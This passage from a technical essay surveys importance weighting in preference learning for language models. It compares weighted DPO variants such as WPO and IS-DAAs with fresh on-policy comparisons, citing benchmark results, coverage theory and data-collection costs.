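L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserved part of the effect, which makes sense because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't. Byrd and Lipton consider the L2 result unsatisfactory for practitioners, since the effective strength of the weights then depends on a penalty unrelated to the distribution shift.

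Later theory softens this conclusion. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains the fading in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect how well a network generalizes after a finite number of training steps, both through the margin and by balancing the old distribution against the new one.

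#### Reward models trained for one pass

Fading is unlikely to affect a reward model trained as in these experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained theirs for one pass over the pairs, with code and settings from the earlier project that OCRM builds on. In a single pass, each update uses pairs that the model hasn't trained on yet. With exact weights, the average update therefore equals the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_\pi$, and the model has no chance to memorize a pair and drive up its margin. The relevant results from Byrd and Lipton are those for early training, when the weights had a clear effect. Fading therefore doesn't explain why OCRM's results showed no trend as the exponent grew, and the small size of the weights is a simpler explanation.

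In the cat and dog experiments, Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so the weights pushed directly towards one label. In preference data, a pair's weight is the same whichever completion won, so it affects the reward model only through the trade-offs between different pairs. Exact pair weights can also be far more extreme than 256 to 1. A log weight of −80, typical of old pairs at a divergence of 40 nats, would keep affecting the model until the margins were large compared with 80.

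Fading matters in practice when a developer trains a large reward model for many passes on a small dataset. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples still worked in that situation. When they left out part of one class, the trained network favoured the other class, and weights in the loss didn't undo this. Rejection sampling is the equivalent for preference data. It keeps a removed pair out of every pass, whereas a pair with a weight of 0.01 can regain its full influence if training continues long enough.

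## Reweighting direct preference optimization, compared with fresh data

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so a developer can reweight the policy's own loss and update the weights at every step. Training already computes each completion's log probability under $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so deriving weights from them adds almost no computation. Weighted versions of DPO have mostly outperformed plain DPO, but none of them uses the full pair weight, and new completions with new labels have brought much larger gains.

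### Weighted Preference Optimization

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives Weighted Preference Optimization from a thought experiment that uses the old dataset as a lookup table of labels. For each prompt drawn, the current policy generates two answers, and the pair is kept only if the table has a label for it. After enough draws, each labelled pair appears in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. This procedure is impractical because the policy would almost never reproduce two stored answers word for word, but multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that product has the same effect. The gradient computation treats the weight as a constant, so training can't reduce the loss by making high-loss pairs less probable.

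The argument works if the table contains every possible pair exactly once. In the toy case with three answers about cats, listing each of the six kinds of pair once and weighting it by $\pi$'s probability of generating it reproduces $\pi$'s mix exactly. Real datasets contain a tiny share of the possible pairs, and $\mu$ determined which ones, so a weight without $\mu$ in the denominator leaves the pairs $\mu$ generates most often overrepresented.

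The raw product is also unusable for long answers. If tokens have a probability of 0.7 on average (as a geometric mean), a pair of 500-token answers gets a weight of about $10^{-155}$. WPO therefore takes the $T$-th root of each completion's probability, which gives 0.7 per answer and 0.49 for the pair:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

This weight depends heavily on the prompt. A policy is confident about nearly every token when it states a fact and much less so when it writes a poem, so its own poems would get low weights. Zhou and colleagues want every answer that the policy itself writes to get a weight of about one. They divide each token's probability by a yardstick from the same next-token distribution. *Greedy alignment* uses the probability of the likeliest token. *Sampled alignment*, the default, uses the average probability of a token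 drawn from the policy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
w_{\text{greedy}} &= \exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\max_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big),\\
w_{\text{sampled}} &= \exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose one prompt calls for an answer in which every position offers two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Another calls for an answer in which every position offers ten equally likely tokens. A long answer sampled from the policy would typically get these weights:

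| Alignment | Two tokens, 0.9 and 0.1 | Ten equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| greedy | 0.80 | 1 |
| sampled | 0.88 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 63,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

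| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO, no alignment | 22.0% | – |
| WPO, greedy alignment | 23.0% | – |
| WPO, sampled alignment | 24.4% | 33.8% |

The figures for DPO and sampled alignment are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points, so the gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points are unlikely to be due to chance. On Mistral, alignment accounts for 2.4 of the 3.8 points. The weights also raised Mistral's win rate from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO, another preference loss.

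The benefit didn't extend to every skill. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 solved 75.8% before preference training, 74.7% after DPO and 72.0% after WPO. Its average over six such benchmarks was 71.6% with DPO and 70.2% with WPO.

### Why a weight without a denominator can help

A length-normalized importance weight would have had almost no effect here, because such weights are nearly equal. WPO's weights vary much more because WPO normalizes a probability instead of a ratio, and probability varies far more between texts than between two similar models on the same text. Weight alignment removes much of the variation that comes from the prompt. The remaining variation measures how often an answer uses tokens that are unlikely under the policy at that point.

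The weight therefore favors answers in the policy's own style, but only mildly. If one answer has an aligned weight of 0.9 and another 0.6, WPO counts the first 1.5 times as much. But if both have 500 tokens and the same normalizing terms, the policy is $1.5^{500}$, or about $10^{88}$, times as likely to write the first. Mild reweighting like this may be all that a developer can use for UltraFeedback, since $\mu$ is a pool of models and token probabilities for some of them are not published.

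The weights can also reduce the effect of pairs that training has made less likely. DPO lowers the probability of losing answers and often that of winning answers too. As a pair becomes less likely under the policy, its weight shrinks and it contributes less to the update. This fits a test in which Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral for five passes over the data. DPO's results fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's held steady. But DPO's best result on AlpacaEval was still below WPO's, so stopping DPO at its best pass wouldn't have matched WPO. Shuffling the weights among the pairs would show how much of WPO's advantage depends on which pairs get which weights.

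### Dividing by the reference model

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, do include a denominator. Their method, IS-DAAs, multiplies the loss by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right).$$

The current policy is in the numerator, so the uncapped weight is correct for the pair if the reference model generated the data. (The paper's formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but its text describes a cap.) Training starts with $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every ratio starts at one and the method begins as ordinary DPO.

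Their argument concerns the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to contain. Write $\rho$ for the winner's log ratio to the reference model minus the loser's. Near $\rho = 0$, a preference loss $f$ is approximately

$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2.$$

The linear term raises the probability of winners relative to losers, and the squared term restrains the policy. If the pairs are sampled from $\pi$, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If they are sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this holds only while the two policies are close. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among four actions. With a small $\beta$, which lets the policy move far, the gradient of the unweighted squared term could even oppose the KL gradient. With importance weights, the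 two gradients stayed close in direction.

The IS-DAAs experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. At the weakest penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its regularized variants overoptimized. Methods other than IS-DAAs tended to peak after 30–40% of the training data and then get worse. The weighted version of DPO kept improving or levelled off, and the square root of its KL divergence stopped changing at about 5.5.

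That distance is about 30 nats. In the normal model, the typical old pair then has a log weight of about −60, so nearly every pair contributes almost nothing to the loss. Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe the effect as implicit early stopping and report that the average ratio fell during training. An average well below one suggests that the dataset no longer contains enough of what $\pi$ generates. By the time the policy stops changing, the weighted loss is probably a poor estimate of the loss on $\pi$'s own pairs. Stopping this way is still useful because it needs no separate evaluation data.

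Limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model can't explain everything, however. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted policy moved further from the reference model than the other policies did and also won more comparisons, possibly because the weights can exceed one, which gives more influence to pairs that the policy has become more likely to write.

The best cap tested was $\log\epsilon = 1$ ($\epsilon \approx 2.7$), with a win rate of about 92%. This cap is severe because, for pairs of 500-token completions with $V = 10$, about 90% of the pairs sampled from $\pi$ would have weights above it, and capping leaves 18% of the total weight.

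Gains on instruction data were smaller. On a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, a GPT-4 model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred one 74.0% of the time with weights and 71.1% without. After training on UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 6.3% with weights and 5.8% without, while $\chi$-PO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty, reached 6.9%. The reference model didn't write UltraFeedback's answers, so the ratio there only measures how far training has changed the probability of each pair. Weighting by it can restrain training but doesn't correct for the data having come from other models.

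### Weights on single answers and on orderings

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies nearly the same cap to single answers rather than pairs. The method trains a policy together with a value function, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. The data are maths answers marked right or wrong. Each answer's loss is weighted by $\min(w, e)$, where $w$ is the policy's likelihood ratio to the base model over the whole completion.

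The denominator is almost right here because the base model generated the answers, 20 for each problem. But it generated them at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p and top-k truncation, and the method's formula divides by the base model's likelihood without those settings.

Ji and colleagues also ran the ablation that was missing from OCRM, training the same method with and without weights. With weights on both the policy's and the value function's losses, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 64.5% of GSM8K problems and 24.9% of problems in the harder MATH set. Without weights on the policy's loss, it solved at most 58.7% and 22.0%. This is good evidence that truncated whole-completion weights can help when the model being trained also wrote the data. The method uses a squared loss on single answers, so the effect on DPO could differ.

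Maximum Preference Optimization also has importance sampling in its name, but it corrects something else. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, treat the two answers as given and let the policy choose which to call better. It chooses $y_w$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Every comparison supplies both possible orderings, so each has a behaviour probability of 1/2 and the ratio can never exceed 2. This avoids the variance problem. But the answers being compared still come from $\mu$ in the old proportions. If half of the old cat answers contain a blunder, those flawed answers keep their full share of the training data, however rarely the new model blunders. The method's practical advantage is that it needs no reference model in memory. Jiang and colleagues report an average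 accuracy of 62.0% on a set of language benchmarks for both their method and DPO.

### New completions and new labels

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the old pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled five answers from the fine-tuned model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which then scored all six. A winner had to score 5 or 6 points, and the loser at least one point less. They call this mixture of on-policy and off-policy answers *hybrid* data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

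| Training data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, WPO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old pairs | 20.6% | 24.4% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| hybrid pairs | 37.9% | 42.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| hybrid pairs, plus old pairs for prompts without one | – | 43.1% | – | 48.6% |

Replacing the old data with new data raised plain DPO's score by 17.3 points on Mistral and 16.0 on Llama 3. Weighting the old data instead raised it by 3.8 and 5.6 points. Weighting the new data also helped, but it added only 1.6 points on Llama 3.

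The comparison overstates the benefit of matching the policy's distribution, because the hybrid data also include answers from a strong model and labels from a strong judge. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers for comparison, so a policy trained on those answers may learn a style that scores well on the benchmark.

In a comparison without GPT-4 Turbo's answers, on-policy data beat the old pairs for Llama 3 but did slightly worse for Mistral, and hybrid data were best for both. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to the low quality of that model's own answers, since DPO trains the model to imitate the better answer in a pair even when both are poor. The old pairs can be more useful to a weak model because better models wrote them.

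### Coverage improvement

The hybrid completions came from the fine-tuned model before preference training, so they match the policy less well as it changes. A developer can instead collect new comparisons in rounds, using completions from the latest policy each time. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this can require far fewer labels than training on a fixed dataset.

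They describe each answer by a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ and consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. The aim is to find the parameters $\theta^*$ of the best policy under a KL penalty. The *coverage* number $C$ measures how informative a sampling policy's answers are for this purpose. It is the smallest number for which the covariance of the features under the best policy is at most $C$ times their covariance under the sampling policy. If the sampling policy almost never varies a feature that the best policy varies, $C$ is large and comparisons reveal little about that feature.

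If the current estimate is at distance $r_k$ from $\theta^*$, a batch of $n$ new comparisons brings the next one to within roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx c\,\frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage within distance $r$ and $c$ collects constants and logarithms. If $n$ is large enough, the new policy is closer to the best one, so its answers have better coverage and the next batch is more informative.

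Suppose $c = 1$, $C(r)$ equals its crude upper bound $e^{2r}$, and the initial policy is at a distance of 3 from the target. Four rounds of 1,000 fresh comparisons reduce the distance to 0.63, 0.060, 0.034 and then 0.033. Collecting all 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy reduces it to 0.32, which is almost ten times the distance after four rounds.

For a target error of $\varepsilon$ and a maximum initial distance of $R$, the numbers of comparisons needed are, up to constants and logarithms,

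$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

The exponential gap is between the factors that multiply coverage, which are $1/\varepsilon^2$ for offline learning and only a logarithm for on-policy rounds. The total number of on-policy comparisons still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ once the term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ dominates. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 1,000,000 comparisons for offline learning and about 46,000 for on-policy learning. On-policy learning also needs a large first batch, because it too starts by sampling from $\pi_0$.

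The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a judge model supplies them, the policy learns that judge's preferences.
- The best policy belongs to the family above, with features that stay fixed during training.
- The best policy's answers vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the best policy. The crude bound $e^{2r}$ satisfies this condition.
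- For the comparison of sample sizes, rewards are bounded and the number of features isn't too large.

A language model's features change as it trains, so a developer can't use the formulas to work out how many labels to buy. The offline lower bound is also a worst-case result, based on a problem built to be hard for the initial policy.

That bound still matters for reweighting because it applies to every method that uses only the old comparisons, weighted or not. The second assumption also makes the policy family correctly specified, so importance weights have no bias to correct in large samples. In this theory, new comparisons have an advantage only because they add information about answers that the old policy rarely generated.

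Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for mixing data sources. If half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on initial coverage. Computing that distribution requires knowing the features and doing a separate calculation for every prompt, so the result doesn't directly justify adding GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

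### Should the winners or the losers be on-policy?

The evidence seems to conflict on which answer a developer should replace if they can replace only one in each pair. Zhou and colleagues tried weighting pairs by only one answer's probability. Using only the loser's probability worked about as well as using both, but using only the winner's did worse than full WPO and, in most settings, worse than unweighted DPO. They conclude that being on-policy matters more for the losing answers.

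*What Matters in Data for DPO?* instead finds that the winners matter most. When the experiments held the winners fixed and varied the quality of the losers, results changed little. When they held the losers fixed and improved the winners, results consistently improved. The paper also derives the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when winners and losers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

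$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the losing answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained policy can be no better than the winning answers. Changing $\pi_l$ on answers that almost never win has little effect on which answers the policy is likely to produce.

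These experiments measure different things. WPO's weights depend on how likely the policy is to write an answer, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies how good the answer is. For example, two rejected answers can be equally bad, although one contains a mistake the current policy often makes and the other a mistake only an older model made. Replacing the second with the first makes the rejected answers more on-policy without changing their quality.

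The failure of winner-only weights is what one would expect if the winners' quality matters most. Suppose GPT-4 wrote an excellent winner in a style that Mistral seldom uses, so its aligned weight is 0.5, while the loser resembles Mistral's own answers and has a weight of 0.9. A second pair has an ordinary winner with a weight of 0.9 and an unfamiliar loser with a weight of 0.5. Winner-only weights favour the second pair, even though its winner is worse, and loser-only weights favour the first. This explanation is less convincing for Llama 3, whose own answers were already better.

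It is also possible that on-policy losers help mainly by doing less damage than losers from another model. The gradient of $\log\pi$ averages to zero over a policy's own completions. If the losers come from the current policy and the multiplier in the DPO gradient is about the same for every pair, the losers' terms cancel on average, leaving only the push towards the winners. This is consistent with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, where a simplified DPO with fixed winners and freshly sampled losers reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. If the losers come from another model, their terms don't cancel, and the update moves probability away from those texts and towards others, including some that nobody has compared.

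Both findings support using pairs with an excellent winner and a loser typical of the current policy. The hybrid data probably contain many such pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo's answers likely reached the required score more often than the fine-tuned model's.

### The cost of old and new comparisons

WPO and IS-DAAs require no extra pass through a model, since DPO already computes the probabilities. Sampled alignment needs the sum of squared probabilities over the vocabulary, which can be computed from the same model output. If the behaviour policy differs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a developer has to score each old completion once with the behaviour policy and can then store the result. In the OCRM experiments, computing the weights took only minutes per round.

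New data cost much more than reweighting. If each of UltraFeedback's 63,000 pairs has its own prompt, the hybrid recipe requires about 315,000 completions from the fine-tuned model, 63,000 from GPT-4 Turbo and 378,000 scores. A model can score a whole text in one pass but has to generate it token by token. Zhou and colleagues report the time only for training, about 1.5 hours for Mistral and 4 hours for Llama 3 on eight H100 processors. Each on-policy round repeats the generation and labelling, and if people supply the labels, their wages and the delay may well outweigh the cost of computing.

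The normal model roughly indicates when the old comparisons are worth keeping. With exact weights, 63,000 old pairs are worth about 42,000 new ones if the policy has moved 0.1 nats per completion from $\mu$. At 1 nat they are worth about 1,150, and at 2.5 nats only about 3, or around 80 in a typical dataset. Labelling 100 new pairs at 2.5 nats would therefore give a more precise estimate than reweighting all the old ones.
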